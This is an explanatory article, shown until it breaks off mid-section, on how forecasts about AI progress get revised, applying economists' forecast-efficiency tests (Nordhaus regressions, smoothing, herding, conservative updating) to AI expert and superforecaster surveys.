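# Gradual forecast revisions and genuine learning about AI progress

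## What a forecast revision is and how it should behave

A forecast revision is the change between two successive answers to the same question from the same person or group. Survey teams, research institutes and public forecasting sites ask the same questions about artificial intelligence every few months or years, such as when machines will match people at most work, how much they will change society, and how likely a catastrophe is. If a forecaster makes full use of what she knows, probability theory limits how her revisions can behave, and economists have tested professional forecasters against those limits since at least the 1980s.

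Forecasts about AI have tended to change in modest steps and in the same direction. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. It asked again nine months later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments) who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

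Suppose the experts raise their forecast by another fifth of a point next year, and again the year after. A reader then has to decide whether the panel learned something each time, or whether it had reason to say 8.5 at the start and took three years to get there. The latest number is the best one to use if the panel learned something each time, but if it was adjusting slowly, the reader should already expect a higher number.

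### Fixed events and news

Forecasts made at different times can be compared only if they concern the same event. A fixed-event forecast is a series of forecasts, made at different times, of the same outcome. "AI's effect by 2040" qualifies, but "How many years until human-level AI?" does not, because the answer shrinks as time passes even if the expected date stays the same. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers for the year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the answers as 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024, and notes that the wait fell from 45 years to 18. Of that 27-year drop, eight years are the time that passed between 2016 and 2024, and the other 19 are the revision.

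In this literature, news means evidence the forecaster could not have predicted from what she already knew. Progress she expected is not news, however impressive it looks. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A forecaster who had said 3.4 hours by December already expected a model that could do roughly three-hour tasks, so only its early arrival was news and a reason to revise her forecast.

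### Why today's forecast must equal the average of later ones

Take a forecaster who puts 20% on some event, and who is waiting for a test result that bears on it. If the test succeeds she will go to 50%. If it fails she will drop to 10%. How likely does she think success is? She has no freedom left here. Write q for the chance of success:

q × 50 + (1 − q) × 10 = 20, so q = 0.25.

If she says instead that success has a 50% chance, her possible later forecasts average 30%, which is inconsistent with her forecast of 20% today. She can fix this by moving to 30% now, or by deciding that a success would raise her forecast less than she thought.

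The general form follows from the law of total probability. For an event A and a possible result E,

P(A) = P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E).

The left side is today's probability. P(A | E) is the probability she will hold if she sees E, and P(A | not E) is the one she will hold if E does not occur. The right side is therefore the average of her possible later forecasts, each weighted by how likely she now thinks it is. If a test has more possible results, the average has more terms, but the rule is the same. Next month's forecast must also equal the average of the forecasts she might hold the month after, so today's forecast equals her expected forecast at any later date. Mathematicians call this rule the martingale property, and a sequence that follows it a martingale.

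Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the same derivation, and most people in AI forecasting use its title as the name for the result. LessWrong's entry of the same name lists the older terms, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Economists describe the same idea as efficiency. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it, so past revisions should not help predict the next one. He checked macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and in fifty of fifty-one tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as the ones before them.

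The rule applies to probabilities and averages, but not to medians. The AI Impacts dates are closer to medians, so a predictable drift in them would not by itself show that anyone was incoherent. The rule also assumes that the forecaster is reacting to evidence. People sometimes revise because they reread an old argument and find it better than they remembered, or because they build a model for the first time. The derivation does not cover revisions that come from thinking harder, which probably accounts for part of many published revisions.

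### What the rule leaves open

The forecaster at 20% is 75% sure that her next revision will be downward. This is allowed because the less likely rise is three times the size of the fall, which makes her expected revision zero: 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0. She may know the probable direction of her next revision as long as she expects no change on average.

Small, frequent revisions are therefore fine, and so are long runs in one direction. Suppose a forecaster starts at 60%, and each month she sees a 95% chance that her forecast will rise one point and a 5% chance that it will fall nineteen. Her expected change is zero. The chance of ten rises in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so an unbroken climb to 70% is the most likely outcome. If she had instead expected rises and falls of equal size, the same run would have had a 1-in-1,024 chance. An outsider who sees only the ten rises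 cannot tell which of these expectations she held.

*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* applies this to people whose worry about AI rises gradually. Someone might believe that AI will end in catastrophe unless somebody, at some unknown time, finds a way to make it safe. Each month without a solution raises her estimate of the risk slightly, and a credible solution would lower it a lot. Telling her to jump to the end of her own trend would be bad advice. The essay also allows for the opposite case, where a sceptic whose doubt rests on one specific obstacle should update all at once when that obstacle is overcome.

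A forecaster's current probability limits the chance she can give to ever reaching a higher one, because it must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Suppose she is at 20% and gives herself a chance c of ever reaching 40%. The cases where she reaches 40% contribute at least c × 40 to the average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. The total must be 20, so c is at most one half. By the same arithmetic, someone at 1% can give at most a one-in-ten chance to ever reaching 10%.

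All of this holds under the forecaster's own beliefs. If the test in the earlier example actually succeeds 60% of the time, her revisions will average 14 points upward, and a better-informed observer could predict that. Her beliefs were still coherent, even though she was wrong about the test. The average also doesn't describe any single revision, because she moves either up 30 points or down 10 and never stays at 20%.

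Yudkowsky's opening example shows why it is hard to judge reasoning from a single history. In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, confessor to many people accused of witchcraft, complained that their accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof of pretense. Anyone who watched one trial would have seen only one of these inferences. AI also has only one history, and most questions about it depend on the same few trends, so twenty forecasts that all rise together may amount to little more than one observation.

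### Who makes the forecasts

The largest groups are surveyed researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, up from 738 in the previous survey. For the latest round, Portfolio reports a 10% response rate and 1,580 respondents in the analysis, with researchers at the leading AI companies probably under-represented. Question wording strongly affects the answers in these surveys. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the 2042 date to 2098. That 56-year gap is about three times the whole revision since 2016, and the survey team could not fully explain it.

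Expert panels such as LEAP survey the same people repeatedly, which makes their revisions easier to interpret. The experts still disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

Superforecasters have a track record on subjects other than AI. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. That skill may not carry over to questions decades away. Some projects include both superforecasters and specialists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) describes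 one, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

On crowd platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. Individual modellers rely more on trends in computing power and investment, or on written arguments that include numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own projections, published in March 2025.

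AI systems now belong on the list. In September 2026, one won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of catastrophic-risk estimates from a group of language models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the dashboard. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cautions that strong results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. These systems are useful for studying revisions because their developers can wipe a system's memory and have it forecast again with no earlier number to stay close to.

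*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, argues that the shift toward earlier dates is more credible because surveys, markets and computing-based models all show it. This agreement is some evidence, but less than it seems, because the people behind these methods see the same model releases and read one another's work. They could all be learning, or they could all be lagging behind the evidence.

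### Four causes of a gradual record

A published forecast that runs 20%, 24%, 28%, 32%, 36%, 40% over five months could come from at least four quite different processes.

Evidence may arrive gradually. For example, five separate surprises might arrive, one a month, each raising the forecast by four points. The forecaster reports her full belief at every stage, and a reader who sees 28% has no reason to expect 32% next.

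She may be smoothing, which means reporting part of a change in belief now and the rest later. If so, her belief reached 40% in the first month, and she moved her reported forecast toward it four points at a time. A reader who knew her habit would use 40% straight away.

Averaging can create the lag even when no individual revises gradually. If ten forecasters start at 20%, and two more of them read an important new report each month and jump to 40%, the group's mean climbs four points a month, although each forecaster moved 20 points at once. Individual forecasts in LEAP also moved a good deal more than the averages show. On the impact scale, 15% of the repeat participants went up and 11% went down by more than a point.

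The last possibility is rational learning about an unknown trend. Suppose the forecaster thinks the event is 60% likely if AI progress is fast and 10% likely if it is slow, and starts with a 20% chance that it is fast. Her overall forecast is then 20%. Each month's results fit fast progress somewhat better than slow, and her probability of fast progress rises from 20% to 28%, 36%, 44%, 52% and 60%. Her forecast then matches the published series exactly. Someone who knew from the start that progress was fast could have predicted the rise, but she could not, and a rational learner can keep revising in the same direction for years.

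A forecast can also climb steadily because the forecaster counts the same evidence more than once. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes a person who hears one acquaintance after another announce a new belief and updates a little toward it each time, without knowing that they all rely on the same finding. Her repeated updating is an error, but she has probably already gone too far, and a reader who extrapolates the trend will be even more wrong than she is.

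## Testing whether one revision predicts the next

Smoothing is the easiest of the four causes to look for in a record of past forecasts, because a forecaster who smooths tends to follow one revision with another in the same direction.

### Nordhaus's regression

Nordhaus built his 1987 test on this pattern. The analyst takes a series of forecasts of one event, works out the revisions, and fits a straight line that relates each revision to the one before it:

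revision = a + b × previous revision + error.

The slope, b, measures how much of one revision carries over into the next. With a slope of 0.4, a 10-point rise is followed by a 4-point rise on average. With a slope of −0.4, the forecaster takes back 4 of the 10 points on average. The constant, a, measures any steady drift. If she makes full use of the information in her past forecasts, both a and b are zero.

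Economists call this weak efficiency, because the test covers only one kind of information, the forecaster's past revisions. A forecaster could ignore every AI model released since 2022 and still pass, as long as the revisions she did make followed no pattern. In the 1985 working paper that preceded the article, Nordhaus linked the idea to efficiency in financial markets. In an efficient stock market, yesterday's price change doesn't help predict today's.

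An analyst can run this test before anyone knows the outcome. This matters for AI because analysts can examine forecasts of its effect on society by 2040 without waiting until then. A related test, which relates the forecaster's final error to her earlier revisions, does need the outcome. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) point out in *Information Rigidities* that this is awkward even in economics, because statistical agencies keep changing their growth figures after publication and the analyst has to choose which version to treat as correct.

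Efficient forecasters would produce positive and negative correlations about equally often, but Nordhaus found positive correlations in fifty of fifty-one tests. Forecasters working in the same years react to the same shocks, so the tests are not fully independent, but luck is still a poor explanation for the result.

Nordhaus and Durlauf had found similar evidence in an earlier study, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (1984). They examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments made from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus (the group's combined forecast). They concluded that forecasters absorbed shocks slowly, as they would if they disliked making large, rapid changes to a published number.

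### How much movement is still to come

Suppose the forecaster keeps a fixed share of her old forecast each time she publishes. Call that share λ. Write F for the published forecast and B for what she actually believes:

F(now) = λ × F(last month) + (1 − λ) × B(now).

With λ at zero she publishes her belief. With λ at 0.5 she goes halfway from her old number to her belief. Last month's forecast followed the same rule, so subtracting last month's equation from this month's gives

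this revision = λ × previous revision + (1 − λ) × change in belief.

If her beliefs are efficient, the change in belief is news that nobody could have predicted from her earlier revisions. The equation therefore has the same form as Nordhaus's regression, and the slope estimates λ. Dovern and colleagues show that the average forecast of a group obeys the same equation under two standard economic theories. In one, each forecaster takes in new information only occasionally. In the other, all forecasters take it in constantly but give it partial weight because it is noisy.

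The model also gives the size of the unpublished remainder. Before she publishes, her belief stands some distance from her old forecast. She closes (1 − λ) of that distance and leaves λ of it open, so

movement still to come = λ / (1 − λ) × last revision.

If a forecast has just risen from 20% to 30% and λ is 0.5, the forecaster's belief is already at 40%, and the other 10 points will appear in later revisions of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. If λ is 0.3, about 4 more points will follow. These are averages, since fresh news can push the forecast up or down. The result becomes more sensitive to λ as λ grows. A λ of 0.4 implies about 7 more points, 0.6 implies 15 and 0.8 implies 40. A rough estimate of λ can therefore give a very bad estimate of where the forecast will end up.

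After a single piece of news, this kind of smoothing produces shrinking steps, because each step is a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between the published forecast and the forecaster's belief. In the previous section's series, 20%, 24%, 28%, 32%, 36%, 40%, every step is four points. If the forecaster had a λ of 0.5, her beliefs must have run 28%, 32%, 36%, 40%, 44%, so after the first month she was still learning something that raised her belief by four points every month. She could instead have believed 40% from the start and decided to publish four points at a time. The formula doesn't describe that rule, and once her forecast reached 40% it would wrongly predict a further rise of four points.

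### Results from economic forecasting

Most later studies use forecasts of economic growth and inflation, where the same institutions repeatedly forecast the same year's figure. *How quickly do forecasters incorporate news?* (Lahiri, Isiklar and Loungani, 2006) tested growth forecasts for 18 countries and rejected efficiency for all of them. Dovern and colleagues extended the work to 36 countries and nearly 190,000 individual forecasts. For three-month revisions, they found slopes of 0.4 to 0.5 for average forecasts and about 0.2 for individual ones.

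Inattention explains little of this, because in any three-month period 80% to 90% of the forecasters changed their number at least once. Most of the gap between the two slopes probably comes from averaging.

The slope also varied with circumstances. Dovern and colleagues excluded forecasts for 2009 made in December 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Including them raised the slope for rich countries at that horizon above 1, which is impossible under any smoothing model. A single crisis can dominate a regression even in a very large data set, and a slope estimated in quiet years may not hold in turbulent ones.

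The Bank of England study by Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, is the best comparison for AI, because its forecasts drifted in one direction and still passed the slope test. It covers a Merrill Lynch survey in which about 70 fund managers forecast UK inflation for the Decembers of 1994 to 2000, typically 23 times each over two years. The researchers derived three tests. If the managers were efficient, their errors should be unrelated to their past revisions, each revision should be unrelated to earlier ones, and their errors should become less variable as the date approached.

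The first test gave mixed results. In the third test, the average size of the error shrank by about 0.03 percentage points a month, but seven events were too few for a formal test to confirm that the variance fell.

On the second test, the slope across all seven events was −0.06, with a standard error of 0.13, so there was no sign of smoothing. Yet the average forecast was too high in six of the seven cases, and the managers lowered it by about 0.04 points a month. The regression's constant accounted for this steady drift, so the drift did not show up in the slope. Britain had changed how it ran monetary policy after leaving the European exchange-rate mechanism in 1992, and Bakhshi and colleagues suggest that the managers may have needed time to learn how low inflation would now be. AI forecasts that move in one direction year after year could have the same explanation, and a slope of zero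 would not be evidence against it.

Arai (2014), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC’s New Economic Projections*, studied the forecasts that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee have published since 2007. The inflation forecasts were mostly consistent with efficiency, but the unemployment forecasts often were not. For unemployment in 2010 and 2011, the committee's slopes were 0.53 and 0.48, while the average forecasts in a survey of private forecasters had slopes of almost exactly zero. The committee members also had access to a staff forecast that was generally more accurate than the private survey, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain the difference.

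Arai offers several explanations. The members may have learned only gradually how the recession was affecting jobs, which would be genuine learning. They may have revised cautiously because the public treats their projections as signals. Unemployment is also much more predictable than growth, which could make any inefficiency easier to detect. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations.

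For unemployment at the end of 2009, the slope was only 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero. But all eight revisions went up, so Arai also counted signs. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, the chance that all eight go in the same direction is 1 in 128. Sign tests are appealing for AI forecasts because they work on short records and ignore the size of each revision.

Sign tests do require rises and falls to be equally likely, though, and efficiency doesn't guarantee that. The forecaster in the previous section who expected many small rises and a rare large fall was efficient, but she would fail a sign test most of the time. Real forecasts can be lopsided too. Dovern and colleagues found that downward revisions to growth forecasts were rarer but larger than upward ones.

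### Negative slopes and the dispute over what a slope means

Some studies find that forecasters take back part of their last revision. In *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions*, Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) collected slopes from earlier papers, ranging from 0.40 for US government forecasts of the corn crop to −0.41 for a British research institute's growth forecasts. The −0.41 slope comes from Clements (1997), *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*.

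Chang and colleagues reject the usual reading that a positive slope means smoothing and a negative slope means over-reaction. Their simplest counter-example is persuasive. Suppose a published forecast is the output of a good model plus a random element of judgement, which is fresh each month and unrelated to the news. A judgement that happens to be high this month raises this month's revision and, because it is gone next month, lowers the next one. The slope is therefore negative even though the forecaster never over-reacted. If her forecasts consist only of fresh random judgement, the slope is exactly −0.5.

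Noise like this can hide smoothing completely. Suppose a forecaster's λ is 0.5 and her belief typically changes by 5 points a month. If each of her survey answers also contains about 2 points of random noise, the two effects cancel and her slope is zero. People answering a long questionnaire about AI could easily produce that much noise by rounding, or by forgetting what they said last time.

In *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing*, Bürgi and Ortiz (2022) found slopes between −0.17 and −0.36 for individual growth forecasts in the main US survey of professional forecasters. The consensus forecast from the same survey had slopes of 0.36 and 0.38 at the two shortest horizons and about zero at the next.

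They trace much of the pattern in individual forecasts to reluctance to change the forecast for the whole year. Suppose someone expects 2% growth in every quarter, and the first quarter comes in at 3%. To keep her annual figure at 2%, she has to cut a later quarter to 1%. When she eventually updates the annual figure, she puts that quarter back to 2%. The forecast for that quarter has gone down and then up, which looks like over-reaction but happened because she was smoothing the annual figure.

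They estimate that this mechanism accounts for 40% to 80% of the apparent over-reaction, depending on the measure. The direct evidence for it is weaker. A one-point rise in the forecast for the current quarter went with a cut of only about 0.02 points in the forecast for three quarters ahead, after they controlled for revisions to the quarters in between. The same thing could still happen with AI forecasts if people adjust their near-term predictions while trying to keep a well-known date for human-level AI fixed.

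A slope of zero is ambiguous too. Chang and colleagues note that it can come from a forecaster who uses her model perfectly, or from one who uses no model and changes her opinion at random. The second forecaster's revisions are unpredictable even though she knows nothing.

Their criticism is right about causes, but it matters less to a reader who only wants to know whether the forecast will keep moving. If revisions carry over at a steady rate b, the expected further movement is b / (1 − b) times the last revision, whatever the reason for the carry-over. To use this estimate, the reader needs the slope b to be real and to last. Accusing the forecaster of holding something back takes more evidence, such as a private forecast that differs from her published one.

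### What five or six revisions can show

Even if a forecaster's revisions are unrelated to one another, the estimated slope will differ from zero by chance. The typical size of that difference, called the standard error, is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of revisions. By convention, an estimate is considered statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. The last column below applies the λ / (1 − λ) formula to the smallest slope that meets this threshold.

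| Revisions | Standard error | Smallest slope that stands out | Further movement it implies after a 10-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 85 points |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 17 points |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 7 points |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 points |

With five revisions, the test can detect only smoothing so heavy that a 10-point rise would be followed by another 85 points, and few probabilities are low enough to rise that far. The test would miss slopes between 0.2 and 0.5, the range economists usually find. For an 80% chance of detecting a slope, an analyst needs about 31 revisions if the slope is 0.5 and about 87 if it is 0.3. With surveys nine months apart, collecting that many revisions would take 23 years and 65 years, respectively.

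The square-root rule is only approximate. In the Bank of England study, each December gave 17 to 23 usable observations, so the rule predicts standard errors a little above 0.2, but the actual ones ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. In very short records, the estimated slope also tends to be too low, by something on the order of one over the number of periods. Dovern and colleagues could treat this bias as minor in their long data set, but with five revisions it could easily be 0.2.

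The AI records are shorter still. LEAP's question about AI's effect by 2040 had produced one revision by the spring of 2026, so there was no earlier revision to compare it with. The AI Impacts surveys have produced three, which moved the predicted date earlier by 2, 12 and 5 years, but these don't support any conclusion about smoothing. Three revisions make only two pairs, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. The slope is −0.7 with a constant in the regression, usually read as strong over-reaction, and about +0.6 without one, usually read as strong smoothing. The surveys were also unevenly spaced, with gaps of six years, one year and one year.

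One remedy is to pool forecasts of several events into one regression. Clements proposed this for cases where each event has only a few forecasts, and Arai measured how much it can help. He simulated forecasters who adjusted too slowly and counted how often the tests detected this. With one target year, the test of correlation between revisions detected it 30% to 53% of the time, depending on the variable, so failing to reject efficiency for a single year is weak evidence that the forecasts are efficient. When he averaged the test over several years, the detection rate rose to between 69% and 83%, and when he also combined all the variables it was almost 100%. Part of that last gain came from the combined test rejecting efficiency too often, since it also did so for 24% of efficient forecasters when the rate should have been 10%.

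Pooling helps less when the same news moves every forecast at once. The fund managers were often forecasting two Decembers at the same time, and a fall in the pound would change both answers. When Bakhshi and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error of their slope rose from 0.09 to 0.13, about as much as if they had lost half their data. The problem would probably be much worse for AI, because one impressive model release can move most of a panel's answers. Pooling also assumes that forecasters smooth their forecasts equally on every question, which is doubtful when some questions get far more public attention than others.

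For now, a reader can only borrow a λ from economics and see how much difference it makes. Suppose LEAP's experts were as slow as the average growth forecast, with a λ of 0.5 per quarter. Their nine-month revision on the impact scale, from 7.86 to 8.06, covers three quarters. If all the news arrived in the first quarter, they had already published seven-eighths of their change in belief, and only about 0.03 points remained. If it all arrived in the last quarter, they had published half, and another 0.20 points remained. Even on this rather pessimistic assumption, adjusting for smoothing would put the experts' true view no higher than about 8.3.

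## Why forecasters hold back part of a revision

The smoothing formula measures how much of a change in belief a forecaster leaves for later, but not why she does so. Economists and psychologists have proposed several explanations, which would produce different patterns in a record of past forecasts. A forecaster who is protecting her reputation already knows where her forecast is heading. One who hasn't thought about the question since March doesn't know, and the news since then is a better guide to her next forecast than her last revision is.

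### Reputation

Clients and readers often judge a forecaster before they learn whether she was right, as they must with forecasts about 2040, but they can look at how she revises. An able forecaster tends to start near the right answer and rarely needs a large correction, so a large revision suggests that her first forecast was poor. In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) built models in which forecasters compromise between being accurate and imitating the forecasting patterns of able forecasters.

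A simple trade-off of this kind leads straight to the smoothing formula. Suppose a forecaster's penalty each month is the squared gap between her published forecast F and her belief B, plus k times the square of her revision:

penalty = (F(now) − B(now))² + k × (F(now) − F(last month))².

She minimises it by publishing

F(now) = (B(now) + k × F(last month)) / (1 + k).

This is the smoothing formula with λ equal to k / (1 + k). If k is 1, a ten-point revision hurts her as much as publishing a number ten points from her belief, so she moves her forecast halfway to her belief. The calculation leaves out the penalties she will face in later months.

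Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested their models on professional forecasts and rejected them. The forecasters' biases resembled those of people with large errors, the opposite of what we would expect if they were imitating the best forecasters. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that the results fitted behavioural explanations, in which forecasters make mistakes.

Reputational pressure may also change over a career. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, she exaggerates her new information. Later she becomes too conservative and won't change her investments in response to new information. The model is about investment decisions, so it applies to forecasters only by analogy. A forecaster who behaved this way would revise too much at first and too little later, and a slope estimated over her whole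 career might be near zero.

Changing a forecast can even help a forecaster's reputation. If able forecasters' information improves faster than other people's, they have good reason to abandon early views more often, and an audience that understands this may see a reversal as a sign of skill.

A forecaster may never reveal some of what she knows. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied an expert who wants people to think she has accurate information. She can credibly communicate only part of what she knows, even when her audience will eventually see the outcome. This result concerns what a report can convey, and it gives no reason to expect her to reveal the rest in her next revision.

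### The cost of revising and the pull of the consensus

A penalty that grows with the size of a revision encourages many small steps. A fixed penalty for each revision discourages them, because ten small revisions incur it ten times and one large revision incurs it once. Barcelona School of Economics' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* lists some of these fixed penalties, such as having to update a model, having to justify the change to supervisors or clients, and looking indecisive. A forecaster may also hold back to stay close to her peers, because she won't look especially bad if they are all wrong together.

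In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) studied both motives using a Bloomberg survey of US inflation forecasts for 2010 to 2019. About 100 forecasters from banks, other financial firms, consultancies and universities took part each year. The survey names each institution, and anyone with a Bloomberg terminal can see the latest forecasts and their average in real time.

The forecasters revised their forecasts in 43% of months, or about five times a year, by an average of 0.25 percentage points each time. New official inflation figures came out every month, so they often left their forecasts unchanged despite relevant news. Rounding to one decimal place explains little of this, because revisions were also infrequent in another survey that accepts three decimals.

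Forecasters above the consensus were more likely to revise down and less likely to revise up, and the reverse was true for those below it. Those further from the consensus made larger revisions. Some of this would happen even if forecasters didn't mind disagreeing with the consensus, because those far from it are more likely to have made a mistake and to correct it.

Baley and Turen then built a model in which beliefs change every month but published forecasts need not. In each month, the forecaster's penalty is

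(forecast − outcome)² + r × (forecast − consensus)² + κ if she revises.

The first term rewards accuracy. In the second, r measures how much the forecaster cares about matching the consensus, and κ is a fixed penalty for each revision. She revises her forecast only when the gain from doing so exceeds κ.

Suppose a forecaster's published inflation forecast is 2%. She now believes inflation will be 2.5%, but she expects the consensus forecast to be 1.5%. The best compromise between the two is about 2.1%, which is too close to 2% to justify a revision. If she instead believes inflation will be 1.5% and expects a consensus of 2%, the best compromise is 1.7%. She revises to that number, which is still 0.2 points above what she believes.

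To match the survey, Baley and Turen set κ at 0.06, which makes the penalty for revising equal to the penalty for one month with an error of about a quarter of a percentage point. They set r at 0.73 in their main calibration, so a forecaster who revises gives about 58% of the weight to her own belief and 42% to the consensus. A separate regression gives an r of 0.79, though one passage of the working paper gives 0.41. The simulated forecasters revise in 40% of months, close to the survey figure, but their average revision is only 0.19 percentage points.

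The evidence for herding depends on including the fixed cost. When Baley and Turen refitted the model without it, r became −0.43, which would mean that forecasters want to stand out from the crowd. Similarly, Gemmi and Valchev found in other survey data that individual forecasters over-reacted to their own information and under-reacted to information everyone shared, as if they were exaggerating their differences. Forecasts made without strategic incentives did not show this bias. Economists therefore disagree about whether reputation pulls forecasts toward the consensus or away from it.

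Moving toward the consensus can also be a sensible way to learn. Baley and Turen assume that forecasters don't learn from the consensus, because each month's official inflation figure makes the previous month's consensus out of date. Nobody publishes an official monthly figure for progress toward human-level AI, so other people's forecasts may contain information that a forecaster can't get elsewhere.

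The most important result for the slope test is that the correlation between one revision and the next was only −0.08. Nordhaus's test would detect no smoothing in these forecasts, although many of the forecasters had held back old information for months. When they did revise, they caught up all at once and left little for the next revision.

The same behaviour can look like over-reaction. Economists often test for over-reaction by asking whether upward revisions tend to leave the forecast too high. In the raw data, forecasts overshot by an average of 0.76 points for each point of revision, after allowing for the gap to the consensus. Baley and Turen then kept only the months in which people revised and removed the estimated pull of the consensus, using

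belief = forecast + r × (forecast − last consensus).

By this formula, a forecaster who has just revised to 2.4% when the last consensus was 2% believes about 2.7%. The overshoot fell to 0.29, so the forecasters still over-reacted, but much less than it appeared from their published numbers.

### Inattention

A forecaster may keep an old forecast because she hasn't looked at the question again. In the simplest model of inattention, she returns to it at random, so her chance of revising doesn't depend on the forecast's age. The Bloomberg forecasters instead became less likely to revise as their forecasts aged. Their chance of revising in the next month was about 50% for a new forecast, less than 30% for a six-month-old one and about 10% for an eleven-month-old one. Baley and Turen attribute the decline to learning, because beliefs change less as the year's inflation becomes clearer. But a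 forecaster who gradually lost interest in the question would produce the same pattern.

A better test is limited to forecasters who revised their forecast for next year's inflation, since they were clearly paying attention and presumably had news to act on. Six months before the end of the year, they still left their forecast for the current year unchanged about 20% of the time, and they did so more often as the year went on. Baley and Turen see this as a preference for stable forecasts. That is plausible for the early months, but by November most of the year's inflation has already happened, so new information may have little effect on the total.

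Incentives affect how often forecasters revise. Baley and Turen cite a Brazilian survey in which forecasters updated more often, and were more accurate, around contests that rewarded precision. At least some of the delay at other times was therefore avoidable.

### Keeping a headline forecast fixed

A forecaster can pay close attention to one number and neglect another that depends on it. As the previous section described, Bürgi and Ortiz traced apparent over-reaction in quarterly growth forecasts to a reluctance to change the annual figure. Another version of their study, *Overreaction through Anchoring*, looks for the offsetting revisions this reluctance would produce within a single calendar year, where they should be strongest. When forecasters raised their first-quarter forecast by one point, they lowered their fourth-quarter forecast by 0.12 to 0.19 points, depending on the method.

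Strong growth in the first quarter did not predict weak growth in the fourth, so forecasters had no economic reason to lower their fourth-quarter forecasts after a strong first quarter. The survey's rules contribute to this pattern because they require the quarterly forecasts to be consistent with the annual one.

Bürgi and Ortiz suggest two reasons why a forecaster might leave the annual forecast unchanged. She may have separate models for the quarter and the year, and trust the annual model more for the annual figure. Or she may have already explained her view of the year to clients and fear that too many "rethinks" will make her look incompetent. After comparing financial and non-financial forecasters, Bürgi and Ortiz favour the separate-models explanation. If they are right, offsetting revisions are weak evidence of reputational caution, even though they look like an attempt to protect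 a public position.

### Giving evidence too little weight

A forecaster may publish exactly what she believes and still revise her forecast too little, because she underestimates how strong the evidence is. In 1968, the psychologist Ward Edwards described people as conservative Bayesians, who update in the right direction but not far enough.

Suppose there are two bags of chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four extra reds make the odds (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. A conservative forecaster might give each chip half its proper weight, multiplying or dividing by the square root of 7/3 instead. Her odds are then about 5.4 to 1, a probability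 of 84%.

Her next revision is predictable to anyone who does the calculation correctly. The probability that the next chip is red is about 69%, higher than she thinks, and her forecast will rise by 1.3 points on average. Conservatism can therefore produce a positive slope in Nordhaus's regression, just as deliberate smoothing does. But when no news arrives, a forecaster who is deliberately smoothing keeps moving toward the belief she already holds, while a conservative one stays at 84% until she sees another chip.

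### Small steps and good forecasting

The largest study of forecasters who move in small steps found that they tend to be more accurate, although the explanations above might suggest that they are doing something wrong. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed forecasts by 515 people on 481 geopolitical questions, which typically stayed open for about three months. The forecasters took part in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015.

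They used half of each person's questions to measure how often she changed a forecast, how far she moved it, and how often she re-entered the same number. They then used these habits to predict her accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared gap between 100% and the probability she gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

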